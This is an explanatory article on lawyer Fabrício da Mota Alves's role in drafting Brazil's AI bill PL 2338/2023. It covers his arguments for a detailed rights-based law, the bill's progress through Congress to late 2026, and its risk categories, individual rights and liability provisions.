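# Fabrício da Mota Alves on Brazil's AI bill PL 2338 and rights-based AI regulation

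## Alves's career and the commission that drafted the bill

Fabrício da Mota Alves is a Brazilian lawyer who practises data protection and digital law in Brasília. In 2022 he sat on the commission of jurists, a group of eighteen legal experts that Brazil's Senate set up to draft a law on artificial intelligence. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the group's draft in 2023 as bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) 2338/2023. In August 2026 the bill was still before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress.

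Alves worked for more than thirteen years as a legislative adviser in Congress, helped draft the bill, and sat on the council that advises the data protection regulator. He also earns his living advising companies on this kind of regulation, which gives him both practical knowledge and a commercial interest.

### Career and present offices

The fullest record of Alves's career is his LinkedIn profile, *Fabricio da Mota Alves*, which the telecoms regulator Anatel keeps on file as his CV. After nearly five years at the law firm TozziniFreire, he became a legislative adviser in the Senate in August 2005. He moved to the Chamber of Deputies in 2008, returned to the Senate in February 2010 and stayed until January 2019. He then spent two years in another private practice before becoming a partner in January 2021 at the law firm Serur Advogados, where he coordinates digital law and data protection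 work. He was also studying for an advanced master's degree in privacy, cybersecurity and data management at Maastricht University while the commission of jurists was sitting.

His second period at the Senate covers the debates on the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law, which Congress passed in 2018. His firm's profile of him, Serur Advogados' *Fabricio da Mota Alves*, credits him with an active part in that process but gives no details. In an August 2026 speech to the Senate, transcribed in Senado Federal's *108ª Sessão Especial* (2026), Alves said he had supplied research and legal analysis for the data protection initiatives of Senator Eduardo Gomes, whom he called a friend. Gomes was later the Senate's rapporteur on the AI bill, the member who reports on it and proposes its final wording. So Alves had a working relationship of some years with the senator who handled his commission's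 draft.

In August 2021 Alves joined the CNPD, the advisory council on data protection, as a representative of the Senate. In November 2023 the National Council of Justice, which supervises the administration of the courts, appointed him to its working group on AI in the judiciary.

Alves no longer sits on the CNPD, although he is sometimes still described as a member. Serur's profile lists him as one, and Gomes, who chaired the August 2026 session, introduced him that way. Alves corrected him, saying that he was proud to have served there but now held office on Anatel's consultative council, over which he presides. The membership list in CNPD's *Relatório de Atividades 2024-2025* (2025) shows that the Senate's two representatives since June 2024 have been Fábio Veras and Wederson Advincula Siqueira, who had been a member of the commission of jurists. Alves told the same session that he co-coordinates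 the bar association's national observatory on cybersecurity, AI and data protection. His place in the judiciary's working group is harder to date, because the CV on file at Anatel is from about April 2024.

Alves was also a partner at the law firm Serur Advogados. Its brochure *Direito Digital, Privacidade e Proteção de Dados* (2021) lists compliance programmes, consultancy, training and litigation, and names him as the partner in charge. A second brochure, *Administrative Law and Regulatory* (2021), names him as a partner in a practice that represents clients before regulatory agencies and supports them in the legislative process. Both date from December 2021, two months before the Senate created the commission. A detailed AI law would presumably bring work to practices like these, so Alves is not a disinterested expert. This is no evidence that any client shaped his views, and a lawyer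 who watches companies struggle with a law learns things that are hard to learn in a university. Still, his arguments for detailed rules should be judged on their merits rather than accepted on his authority.

### The data protection system and two styles of regulation

The LGPD governs how companies and public bodies may collect, use and share information about people, and gives those people rights over that information. As Gomes explained in the 2026 session, whether a use is lawful depends not only on consent but also on whether the collection was necessary, the purpose legitimate and the use proportionate. In February 2022, the month the Senate created the commission of jurists, Congress added data protection to the constitution as a fundamental right.

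In that session, Alves described the LGPD as the recognition of a right and said it was not created to punish. He contrasted organisations that treat privacy as a legal checklist with those that treat it as the basis of trust in their business. He also complained that a significant part of the population still does not know the law, and that no public body has made awareness of it a priority.

The ANPD, the national data protection authority, enforces the LGPD. It began work in 2020 as a body attached to the presidency and became an autonomous public entity in 2022. According to the minutes in CNPD (2025), Provisional Measure 1.317 of 2025 turned the authority into an agency. A provisional measure is an executive act that takes effect at once but that Congress must then confirm. Law 15.352 of 2026 completed the change, and the ANPD now has the decision-making autonomy of a federal regulator.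 It kept its initials because *autoridade* and *agência* begin with the same letter.

The CNPD, on which Alves sat, is only an advisory body. It proposes guidelines for national data protection policy, suggests actions to the ANPD, and organises studies and hearings. Its 23 seats go to the federal government, both houses of Congress, the councils that oversee judges and prosecutors, the internet steering committee, civil society, research institutions, business and labour. The president of Brazil appoints the members.

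Lawmakers who turned from personal data to AI could choose between two styles of regulation. One, risk-based regulation, sets stricter rules as the possible harm grows. At one of the commission's hearings, Gustavo Xavier de Camargo of the technology industry association P&D Brasil repeated an earlier witness's example. He said a driverless vehicle that sows seed on a farm carries a very different risk from a driverless car in city traffic, although the technology may be much the same. A risk-based law would place few requirements on the farm vehicle and many on the car.

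Rights-based regulation starts from the person affected by a decision. If a bank's software turns down a loan application, a rights-based law gives the applicant an enforceable right to an explanation and a human review. Risk-based rules and individual rights partly make up for each other's weaknesses. An applicant protected only by risk-based rules has to hope that a regulator is watching the bank, while rights alone depend heavily on people noticing that an automated decision has wronged them and having the energy to complain.

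The commission aimed to reconcile a risk-based approach with a regulatory model based on rights, according to its explanatory statement, printed in Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022). Some rights, such as the right to information, would apply whenever a person deals with an AI system. Stronger rights would apply where the system has significant effects on someone's life, and companies' duties would increase with the risk. The commission also rejected the idea that a country must choose between protecting rights and encouraging innovation. That position is difficult to demonstrate, though Camargo, speaking for manufacturers, had closed his testimony with nearly the same words.

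### The commission of jurists

The president of the Senate created the commission on 17 February 2022 to merge three pending AI bills, PL 5051/2019, PL 21/2020 and PL 872/2021, into a substitute text that would fully replace their wording. The commission could not legislate, and senators were free to adopt, rewrite or shelve its draft. Much of the criticism at the hearings concerned PL 21/2020, a short bill by Deputy Eduardo Bismarck that the Chamber had already passed. Witnesses objected that it contained no sanctions and no means of enforcement.

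Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, presided over the commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, a professor of civil law at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur. The other members, besides Alves, were Georges Abboud, Estela Aranha, Bruno Bioni, Frederico Quadros D'Almeida, Danilo Doneda, Ana Frazão, Clara Iglesias Keller, Juliano Maranhão, Claudia Lima Marques, Filipe Medon, Victor Marcel Pinheiro, Wederson Siqueira, Thiago Sombra, Mariana Valente and Miriam Wimmer.

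Data protection specialists were prominent in this group. Doneda had helped draft the LGPD and served on the first CNPD, Bioni founded the organisation Data Privacy Brasil, and Wimmer is now a director of the ANPD. One witness, Andriei Gutierrez of the Brazilian Chamber of the Digital Economy, a trade body, questioned whether that experience would transfer to AI. He supported an AI law for the sake of legal certainty, but said that privacy is a fundamental right whereas AI is a technology, so the model that had worked for personal data might be wrong for AI. The objection has some force, since a law about a technology has to cover seed drills as well as credit scores. The commission's draft partly answers it, because the stronger rights depend on what a system does to a person, not just on whether it uses AI.

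The members were all jurists, so technical knowledge had to come from outside. The commission's claim to breadth therefore rests on the people it consulted. It wrote in its final report that it had sought speakers from the public sector, universities, industry and civil society, from different regions and of multiple racial and gender identities. That description does not apply to the eighteen members who drafted the bill.

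The consultation was large. The commission held its first formal meeting on 30 March 2022 with a deadline of 120 days, and in July the Senate's president gave it another 120. Over four days in April and May, it heard more than fifty speakers on twelve panels, for more than thirty hours in total. It received 102 written submissions from public bodies, companies, academics, civil society and individuals. On 9 and 10 June, it held an international seminar of seven panels, whose more than twenty speakers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt and Irina Orssich, who headed AI policy at the European Commission. The Senate's research staff contributed a study of more than 600 pages on the authorities that deal with AI in 31 OECD countries.

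The disagreement at the hearings that matters most for Alves's later arguments was over whether the law should state general principles or lay down concrete duties. In its summary, the commission quoted twelve speakers who wanted to go beyond principles, all from universities or civil society organisations, and four on the other side. Of those four, Ana Paula Bialer, a practising lawyer, advised against spelling out rights in detail, and the computing researcher Diogo Cortiz warned that a very specific general law could make the technology's development unworkable. The other two, Anderson Schreiber and Caitlin Mulholland, were law professors, so the split was not simply between business and its critics. Two more speakers thought Brazil had no need to hurry. These counts are a rough measure of opinion, since the commission had picked the speakers.

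On 18 May the members reviewed the hearings and divided the drafting among five subgroups:

| Subgroup | Coordinator |
| --- | --- |
| Concepts, foundations and principles | Clara Iglesias Keller |
| Rights and governance rules | Miriam Wimmer |
| Risk categories and impact assessment | Bruno Bioni |
| Measures to encourage innovation | Mariana Valente |
| Supervision and enforcement | Danilo Doneda |

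More than a dozen internal meetings followed between June and December. The commission approved its report unanimously on 1 December 2022 and sent it to the president of the Senate with a letter dated 6 December. The draft law had 45 articles, and the full report, including summaries of testimony and appendices, ran to about 900 pages. Doneda had died by then, and his colleagues dedicated the report to him.

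### What Alves did on the commission

Alves appears in the commission's list of members as "Fabrício de Mota Alves", a misspelling that can cause searches for his name to miss the entry. His name is spelled correctly elsewhere in the same document.

Alves's most visible role was on 29 April 2022, when the commission held its third meeting. He opened the meeting and presided over it, according to the minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). The three panels dealt with the economic and social benefits of AI, experience in particular sectors, and degrees of risk. Alves read out the programme, gave each guest fifteen minutes and handed the first panel to Valente and Pinheiro, who moderated it by video link. Rosilda Prates, the first witness, addressed him as president of the commission, but he was only chairing for the day and Cueva remained president.

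At that first panel, Camargo asked the commission for a central regulator to coordinate the sector regulators, a defined list of sanctions like the one in the LGPD, liability rules that vary with risk, and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which companies test new products. All four are in the December 2022 draft in some form. Other witnesses asked for similar things, so nobody can trace an article of the draft to that panel, let alone to its chair.

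Two weeks later, on 13 May, Alves and D'Almeida moderated a panel on supervision, as Doneda announced at the opening of Senado Federal's *Reunião 13/05/2022* (2022).

Much less is public about the drafting itself. In its final report, the commission singled out Alves and six other members for their active part in writing and merging the provisions. None of the seven coordinated a subgroup, so the mention may be partly a courtesy to colleagues without a title. But four other members also coordinated no subgroup and were not mentioned, which suggests that Alves did more than attend.

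The commission did not record who wrote which article. Its members voted unanimously for the text as a whole, but they may have had many private reservations about some of its 45 articles. The evidence for Alves's own opinions is therefore what he said and wrote under his own name, beginning with his testimony to the Senate in October 2023.

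## Alves's case for a detailed law and the bill's passage through Congress

Alves testified on 17 October 2023 before the temporary committee, the group of senators who examined PL 2338 and related bills in 2023 and 2024. The committee was holding a public hearing on the jurists' final report, and it gave about ten minutes each to five former members of their commission: Mendes, Alves, Bioni, Maranhão and Sombra. Only Alves came in person, according to the transcript, Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). All five had helped to produce the draft, so the senators heard its opponents' objections only second-hand.

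### Two bills treated as rivals

Alves began by complaining that, since Pacheco had introduced the bill, people had treated it as a rival to PL 21/2020 and argued over which was better. He thought this was a mistake. In his account, Bismarck wrote PL 21/2020 with the knowledge he had at the time, the Chamber held hearings, changed the text and passed it, and the Senate then asked specialists to take the work further. He said the commission of jurists had built on the Chamber's text and improved it. He conceded that the commission had not taken in every interest and view, but said that doing so was mainly the job of the two houses of Congress.

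He then argued that nobody could still seriously dispute the need to regulate AI, and that the only open question was how. Many specialists, including AI developers, had pointed out the technology's risks, and by passing PL 21/2020 the Chamber had publicly declared that it wanted a law.

The Chamber's vote gave Alves less support than he needed, because deputies had voted for a short bill with no sanctions. A supporter of that bill could agree that the vote settled whether to regulate, and argue that it also settled how.

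His claim of continuity is also stronger on procedure than on content. PL 21/2020 was one of the bills that the commission had to merge, but Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright in Brazil in 2025* (2025) describes it as "summarily discarded" on reaching the Senate, and PL 2338 as a substantially different proposal. "Summarily" is unfair, since PL 21/2020 reached the Senate in February 2022 and Senado Federal dates its shelving to 10 December 2024, the day the Senate passed PL 2338. The description of PL 2338 as substantially different seems right, because a bill with enforceable rights and penalties requires much more of companies than one without them.

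### Does more text help?

Alves next answered those who wanted a law that stated only principles and left the details to regulators and courts. He found the demand curious, because the commission's draft already contained principles, foundations and guidelines. That is true, but it doesn't address the critics' objection to the duties that came after the principles.

His other answer deserves more attention. It can be set out like this:

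1. Brazilian courts often depart from the wording of a law, even when the wording is perfectly clear.
2. A law that contains only principles leaves them still more room to do so.
3. A fuller law gives people better tools to apply it, or to demand that others apply it.
4. Congress should therefore prefer the fuller law.

Alves said that the interpretation of a law tends to follow the social, economic and legal context instead of the text. Without naming a particular case, he gave the example of constitutional review, where Congress has repeatedly had to adjust to how courts read its measures.

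The first step in Alves's argument undermines his conclusion, because it is hard to see why judges who disregard one clear sentence would respect the next. Constitutional review also fits his argument poorly, because a court can strike down a precise article as easily as a vague one, and a long law gives challengers more articles to attack.

Alves's argument works better if we separate vagueness from disregard, because detail in a law does a lot to reduce vagueness but rather little to prevent disregard. Suppose the law requires only that AI systems be "transparent", and the bank's software refuses a loan. A judge must then decide whether the bank owes the applicant an explanation at all, and how full it has to be. Reasonable judges will differ without any of them being clearly wrong. Now suppose the law grants a right to know the main criteria behind the decision. A judge can still misread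 it, but the applicant's lawyer can cite the article on appeal, a regulator can act on it without waiting for a court, and the bank knows what to prepare. Alves's third step therefore still holds, but he would have done better to leave out the first.

A detailed law also has drawbacks. When a law lists duties, people can argue that anything not listed is allowed, and precise wording becomes outdated. Senator Marcos Pontes, who opened the hearing, had warned against a law so restrictive that it would be out of date the day after publication. Bioni replied that the bill provided for revising its risk categories.

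Bioni also defended a detailed law on grounds that do not depend on any view of the courts. He said that taking principles seriously requires a minimum of procedure. A principle of non-discrimination would achieve nothing without rights to explanation and transparency, or algorithmic impact assessments, in which a company examines what its system could do to people before and during its use. Someone who has suffered discrimination has to be able to find out how the system reached its decision.

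This is a better argument than Alves's, though it leaves open how much procedure is enough and who should write it. A supporter of the short law could reply that the regulators for banking or health should write the procedures, since they know their sectors. Alves's answer was that without a common reference, each regulator and each sector would end up with its own ethical standard. That is a good reason to put some shared rules in the statute, but it hardly settles whether a given duty belongs there or in a later regulation.

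Lawyers disagree about how detailed the law should be. The Institute of Brazilian Lawyers (IAB) called the July 2024 version of the bill extremely complex and favoured general principles in its opinion on that text.

### Detail and investment

Alves told the senators that legal certainty was behind everything he had said. Developers who know the standards in advance can build to them instead of having to guess. He added that the law must leave room for innovation and called this the great challenge, but he did not say how much room.

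Maranhão told the senators that supporters of PL 21/2020 thought the governance rules in PL 2338 were so detailed that they could hold back investment. Supporters of PL 2338 replied that a law made up of generalities gave investors no legal certainty. Maranhão himself thought neither bill had specific rules to remove Brazil's existing institutional obstacles to investment in innovation.

Maranhão gave the example of public bodies, which tend to develop AI systems in-house because procurement rules are too rigid for buying custom-made ones. He suggested that national science and technology funds could pay for computing capacity, databases and training, and that the law could make it easier for industry to invest in public universities, as it does in Germany. Large general-purpose models were costing hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and he wanted Brazil to build some of them, starting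 with models in Portuguese, instead of only applying other countries' products. He said the commission had discussed rules of this kind and left them out. Maranhão directed an institute that runs a forum on responsible AI for companies and public bodies, so he was speaking partly from what its members had told him.

If he is right that slow procurement and scarce computing power are what hold companies back, neither a shorter law nor the certainty of a longer one will bring the investment its supporters expect. But his point doesn't refute the objection to a detailed law, because compliance costs can still put off a small company even where other obstacles matter more.

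People on very different sides of the debate appeal to legal certainty. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2023), a coalition of digital rights groups, defended regulation as a source of legal certainty and a safeguard against discrimination. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, blamed the lack of a specific AI law for legal uncertainty. Both positions support having a clear law, but they don't settle how long or detailed it should be. More detail makes a company's obligations easier to know and usually more expensive to meet. No witness at the hearing offered data on which effect matters more for investment. Sombra cited an estimate that AI could add up to 6.5% to Brazil's GDP, but that estimate concerns the value of the technology and has no bearing on the choice between the bills.

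### The LGPD as a precedent

Alves's last argument drew on his time as a Senate adviser during the making of the LGPD. He told the committee that the country understood data protection far better in 2018, when the law passed, than in 2002 or 2004. He had kept the documents that different sectors submitted, and he found better technical arguments and a better grasp of the economic effects in those from 2018 than in those from 2015. He believed the same thing was happening with AI, and said that anyone who claimed to know already how to regulate it was flatly wrong.

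He is a credible witness on this point, although he did not quote the documents. Bioni drew a more practical lesson from the same history. He said the data protection debate had been stuck until most participants accepted the executive's bill as their starting point, which let business, civil society and academics refine a single text. He asked the senators to use PL 2338 in the same way.

Gomes had his own reason to want a single text with specific amendments. He complained that he had heard many warnings about the commission's work but received no usable proposals. One critic had talked to him for five minutes and could not name a solution.

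The LGPD is only one case, and by Alves's own dates the debate over it lasted well over a decade. Legislators have less time with AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day before the commission approved its report, and within a year Maranhão was telling senators that such models had changed the structure of the market. A long debate can improve a law, but the subject may change before the debate ends. A text could also mature by getting shorter, as legislators remove articles that nobody can justify.

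### From the temporary committee to the Senate vote

The temporary committee had started work in August 2023 with a limit of 120 days, but it took almost sixteen months. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 18ª Reunião* (2024) lists Carlos Viana as the committee's president and Pontes as vice-president. Gomes presented his first substitute text on 24 April 2024. ITS Rio's *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), a technology policy institute's response, covered only a few issues because the deadline for comments was short.

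The later steps are in the Senate's official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*:

| Date in 2024 | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 4 July | Gomes reads a revised text to the committee |
| 9 July | The committee postpones its decision after Senator Marcos Rogério asks for a delay |
| 4 September | The committee holds a hearing on self-regulation and good practice |
| 28 November | Gomes presents another version |
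| 3 December | Gomes revises it again, and the committee puts off its meeting |
| 5 December | The committee approves the text and asks for an urgent vote |
| 10 December | The full Senate approves it |

Senators proposed almost 200 amendments in committee, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). Gomes had accepted 21 in full and 20 in part by July, and 27 in full and nearly 60 in part by 5 December. The text was still changing in response to argument, as Alves had predicted, though these counts don't measure whether it was improving.

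The first article of *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, as Pacheco (2023) introduced it, set out the aims of protecting fundamental rights and ensuring safe and reliable systems. The July 2024 version, as IAB quoted it, added the aim of stimulating responsible innovation. This was a concession, at least in words, to the concern about investment, though a statement of aims does not make procurement easier.

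Industry continued to oppose the bill. Shortly before the committee's vote, Brasil de Fato named the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta among the opponents. The confederation and a Washington-based technology trade association had both sent speakers to the September hearing. According to Rainforest Journalism Fund, technology companies worked through associations, law firms and lobbying groups, less openly than when they opposed an earlier bill on disinformation.

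By then the dispute had shifted from how detailed the law should be to the cost of its copyright requirements. Under the text that the Senate passed, companies would have to pay rights holders when they train commercial AI systems on protected works. The Brazilian Association of Software Companies and other business groups warned that the requirements could make it unfeasible to develop AI in Brazil. The Rio Times, an English-language news site, called copyright the most contentious part of the bill.

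The committee approved the text after a deal between party blocs. In the full Senate, Gomes recommended rejecting the remaining amendments, and the senators adopted his text with one wording correction. Senators Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta asked to have their opposition recorded. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

The Senate's choice of bill also affected which house would make the final decision on amendments. Under article 65 of the constitution, each house reviews the other's bills, and an amended bill goes back to the house where it started. In October 2023 Alves had described the process as the review of a text that the Chamber had already approved. If the Senate had amended PL 21/2020, deputies would have made the final decision on its changes. The Senate instead passed PL 2338, which started in the Senate, so any changes the deputies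 make must go back to the senators.

Alves has made no known public statement on the 2024 substitute texts, the Senate vote or the later delays in the Chamber. His testimony was about the bill as it stood in October 2023, so it is not evidence that he approved of the version the Senate passed fourteen months later.

### In the Chamber of Deputies

Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, created a special committee for the bill in April 2025 through an *Ato da Presidência* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025). Deputy Luísa Canziani became its chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro its rapporteur. When the committee began work on 20 May, it had ten plenary sessions to give its opinion, according to the company blog Brownpipe.

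The committee's own timetable was longer from the start. Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) set aside June to September 2025 for public hearings, with a report, debate and vote to follow. The organisers planned balanced panels, and the first topic was the definition of AI and the merits of different models of regulation. Deputies were reopening the question of how to regulate, which Alves had identified two years earlier as the remaining question. The committee was still gathering views on 24 November, when it held a seminar in Fortaleza that Carneiro and Fernandes summarised for its members in *Informação Técnica*.

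In early June 2026, Motta was aiming for a decision in the special committee by 9 June and in the full Chamber by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week. Ribeiro was still writing his report, and Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first, according to O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). Article 65 is probably why he wanted one, since senators could otherwise undo the deputies' changes. By mid-July the Chamber had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

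Related proposals moved separately. In June, Ribeiro asked the Chamber to prioritise a bill of incentives for data centres but refused to put the incentives into PL 2338 (Sobreira, 2026, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*). That separate bill would address part of Maranhão's complaint. The same month, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers, including transparency and human review of automated decisions (TeleSíntese, 2026, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*). These rights overlap with those in the jurists' draft, so parts of the draft could become law without the rest.

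PL 2338 was still under discussion in the Chamber on 1 October 2026, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). It was still there on 5 November, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). In early December deputies passed a different bill, on competition in digital markets, which could put companies such as Meta and Amazon under special antitrust rules, as The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026) reported. No vote on PL 2338 had been reported by 5 December. The congressional session ends on 22 December, so the decision will probably fall to the newly elected deputies who take office on 1 February 2027.

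## Risk categories, individual rights and liability for harm

PL 2338 sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The 2023 bill, as published by the Senado Federal, banned some uses as an excessive risk and allowed high-risk uses only under extra duties. All other systems had to meet a short list of general duties. A system's risk category also affected what victims had to prove to get compensation.

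Alves has made no known public statement on the bill's risk categories or on liability for harm. The commission wrote the rules collectively, and senators later changed many of them.

### How the 2023 bill classified systems

Article 13 would have required developers to assess every AI system before selling it or putting it into service, and to record its degree of risk. This duty covered film recommenders as well as diagnostic tools. For a general-purpose system, such as a large language model, the developer had to include its intended uses in the assessment. A developer who concluded that a system was not high risk had to document the assessment so that the regulator could check it later.

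Article 14 banned three kinds of use:

- subliminal techniques that lead people to endanger their health or safety, or to act against the foundations of the law
- systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a group, such as children or people with disabilities, to the same end
- scoring by public bodies, based on people's social behaviour or personality, to decide who gets access to goods, services and public policies.

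The ban on scoring covered only "illegitimate or disproportionate" schemes, so someone would still have had to decide which schemes were acceptable.

Article 15 dealt separately with remote biometric identification, such as police cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. Police could use it continuously in public places only if Congress passed a specific federal law and a judge authorised it in an individual criminal case. Even then, they could use it only for crimes with a maximum prison sentence above two years, searches for victims or missing people, and crimes in progress. In its final report, published by the Senado Federal, the commission explained that many of the contributions it received had warned of the danger of this technology.

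Article 17 listed fourteen high-risk uses: safety devices in critical infrastructure, education, recruitment and management of workers, access to essential services, credit scoring, emergency dispatch, the administration of justice, driverless vehicles that could injure people, health care, biometric identification, three kinds of criminal or administrative investigation, and border control. The list therefore covers the bank's loan software, but probably not the driverless seed drill unless people work near it.

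The regulator could add uses to either category under article 18 if they met at least one of nine criteria. These included the number of people affected, the potential for serious harm or discrimination, how hard the harm would be to reverse, and how opaque the system was. The regulator first had to consult the sector's own regulator, hold public hearings and analyse the impact of the change. The criteria were a weak limit because almost any commercial system could negatively affect someone's use of a service, which was enough to meet one of them.

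### Duties and the impact assessment

Article 19 imposed some duties at every level of risk. Developers and operators (the companies and public bodies that use AI in their work) had to tell people when they were dealing with AI, guard against discriminatory bias in the data, respect data protection law and keep the system secure.

For high-risk systems, article 20 added requirements for documentation, automatic logs, tests of accuracy and robustness, and measures to make results explainable. People supervising such a system had to be able to understand its limits, override its results and stop it. They also had to know that people tend to trust a machine's answers too readily. Public bodies had to consult the public before using a high-risk system, and to stop using it if they could not substantially reduce its risks.

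The most demanding requirement was the algorithmic impact assessment in articles 22 to 26. A team with technical, scientific and legal knowledge had to prepare the assessment, identify the risks, reduce them and monitor what remained. The team had to record the system's benefits and foreseeable harms, how likely and severe those harms were, how many people they could affect, and the results of tests for discrimination. Where harm could be irreversible, the team had to consider even incomplete or speculative evidence.

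The company had to send the assessment to the regulator, publish its conclusions except for trade secrets, and update it throughout the system's life with some public participation. If the company discovered an unexpected risk after launch, it had to immediately tell the regulator and the people affected.

The assessment team needed "functional independence", but its members could be the company's own employees unless the regulator required outsiders. Companies would probably have assessed their own products in most cases. Publishing the conclusions partly addressed this problem, because outsiders could compare them with what happened later.

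### What senators changed

Gomes, the Senate's rapporteur, listed seventeen main changes in the version he presented on 28 November 2024. According to Gomes, in *Complementação de Voto*, the new text was more favourable to innovation and relied less on checks before a product's release. The main differences in classification and duties were these:

| Subject | 2023 bill | Version of 28 November 2024 |
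| --- | --- | --- |
| Preliminary assessment | Compulsory for every system (art. 13) | Good practice |
| Banned uses | Three kinds (art. 14) | Also systems that enable or facilitate child sexual abuse material, whatever the company's intention |
| Remote biometric identification | Allowed for police only under a separate law (art. 15) | Listed as an excessive risk (art. 13) |
| Education | Includes systems that assess or monitor students (art. 17) | Only systems that are a determining factor in selection or that assess academic progress |
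| Adding high-risk uses | Scale of use is a criterion (art. 18) | Scale is no longer a criterion (art. 15) |
| Division of duties | Developers and operators share most duties (art. 20) | Each has specific duties according to its role |
| Impact assessment | Central regulator sets the rules (arts. 24–25) | Sector regulators have a larger role, and public participation comes afterwards |

Gomes revised the text twice more before the Senate voted. For example, he rejected an amendment on safety measures for chatbots in November but had partly accepted it by 3 December, according to the bill's official record at Senado Federal. His November report therefore shows the direction of the changes more reliably than the exact wording the Senate passed. An unofficial English translation, AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023*, can also mislead readers, because the copy dates from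 November 2025 but contains the 2023 text.

The change to the preliminary assessment may matter most in practice. Gomes refused to delete the assessment because he considered it important for sorting systems by risk, but he made it voluntary. A company with a high-risk product still has the high-risk duties, but it no longer has to check first whether they apply. After an accident, a regulator may find no record of why the company thought its product was harmless. The maker of the film recommender, however, avoids some unnecessary paperwork. Senators could have kept the assessment mandatory only for products close to the high-risk list.

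Gomes's reason for removing scale as a criterion is unconvincing. He argued that the criterion could burden too many companies because most AI systems learn from large volumes of data. But the 2023 criterion measured how many people a system affected, over what area and for how long. A mistake in one bakery's hiring tool does much less damage than a mistake in a tool that thousands of employers use, even if both learned from the same amount of data.

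He was more persuasive in rejecting an exemption for AI systems that courts use under human supervision. He argued that supervisors may rely too much on a system's results, so their presence does not necessarily lower the risk.

Gomes made a further change to the high-risk criteria at the opposition's request, Brasil de Fato reported, removing the requirement that regulators consider whether a system could threaten the integrity of information. An expert quoted in the article thought the removal might make little difference, because information integrity remained among the law's foundations.

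In its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), Data Privacy Brasil supported the November version as a balance between innovation and rights, despite what it called setbacks for workers. A year later, Brazil's internet steering committee, CGI.br, urged legislators to keep and strengthen the risk categories. ITS Rio (2024) had a more basic objection to Gomes's first substitute, which was that the text did nothing about concentrated markets, a problem that sorting systems by use does little to address. It wanted risk control to be one of three parts of the law, alongside competition and innovation.

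### Rights of the people affected

Article 5 of the 2023 bill listed six rights, none of them limited to high-risk systems:

| Right | When it applied in 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| Information before using or dealing with a system | Any system |
| Explanation of a decision, recommendation or prediction | Any system, on request |
| Privacy and data protection | Any system |
| Non-discrimination and correction of bias | Any system |
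| Contesting a decision | Relevant legal effects or a significant impact on the person's interests |
| Human participation and review | The same condition, with a stricter rule for irreversible effects and risks to life |

A company had fifteen days to give an explanation and could extend the deadline once by another fifteen. The explanation had to be free and understandable, and cover the data, the main criteria and how much the system had contributed to the decision. If human review was provably impossible, the operator had to find another effective way to reconsider the case. If a decision could be irreversible or endanger someone's life or physical safety, a human had to make the final decision.

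In November 2024, Gomes limited the stronger rights (explanation, contestation and human review) to people affected by high-risk systems, dropping the test of "relevant legal effects". None of his seventeen changes limited the rights to information, privacy or non-discrimination in this way. He also made all the rights subject to technical feasibility, with effective alternatives where they are not feasible.

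This gives companies certainty, because they can look up a category more easily than they can predict how badly a decision will affect someone. But it disadvantages people harmed by unlisted systems. The 2023 list, for example, did not include software that helps landlords choose tenants. A rejected applicant could still have contested the software's decision under the 2023 bill by showing that it significantly affected her interests. She would first need regulators to treat the software as high risk under the later version.

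### The liability panel of May 2022

Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm even without being at fault. Under presumed fault, the defendant counts as at fault unless it proves otherwise. The commission used both, after hearing four civil lawyers on 13 May 2022. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) contains their testimony.

The lawyers mainly objected to the rule in PL 21/2020 that based liability on fault. They doubted that one rule could suit every use of AI, and Anderson Schreiber and Caitlin Mulholland thought existing law could resolve most liability questions. But none of them simply told the commission to leave liability out of its draft.

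Schreiber pointed out that the Civil Code already imposes strict liability on activities that carry unusual risk, and that consumer law does so for most businesses. He therefore thought that AI creates no gap in the law. He compared choosing one liability rule for all AI to choosing one for all medical techniques. He accepted that more detailed rules could be useful if legislators based them on particular uses.

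Mulholland objected to a fault rule on practical grounds, because a victim would have to identify what the developer did wrong and the system might be too opaque for anyone to tell. She preferred strict liability as the general rule, applied through the existing Civil Code, and suggested compulsory insurance. Nelson Rosenvald added that lawyers do not agree on what fault-based liability means. He wanted courts to treat companies more favourably if they take exceptional care, so that liability would also encourage prevention.

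Gisela Sampaio compared a fully driverless car with an app that recommends treatments to a doctor. If she had to choose one rule for manufacturers and developers, she would choose strict liability. But the doctor using the app makes the final decision, and consumer law holds independent professionals liable only when they are at fault. She thought a single rule for doctors and car owners would make even less sense than one for manufacturers.

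### Why the commission included liability

In article 27, the commission made developers and operators strictly liable for harm from high-risk and excessive-risk systems, each to the extent that it contributed. For other systems, it presumed fault. Defendants could avoid liability by proving that they had not released, used or profited from the system, or that the harm came entirely from the victim, a third party or an external event beyond their control.

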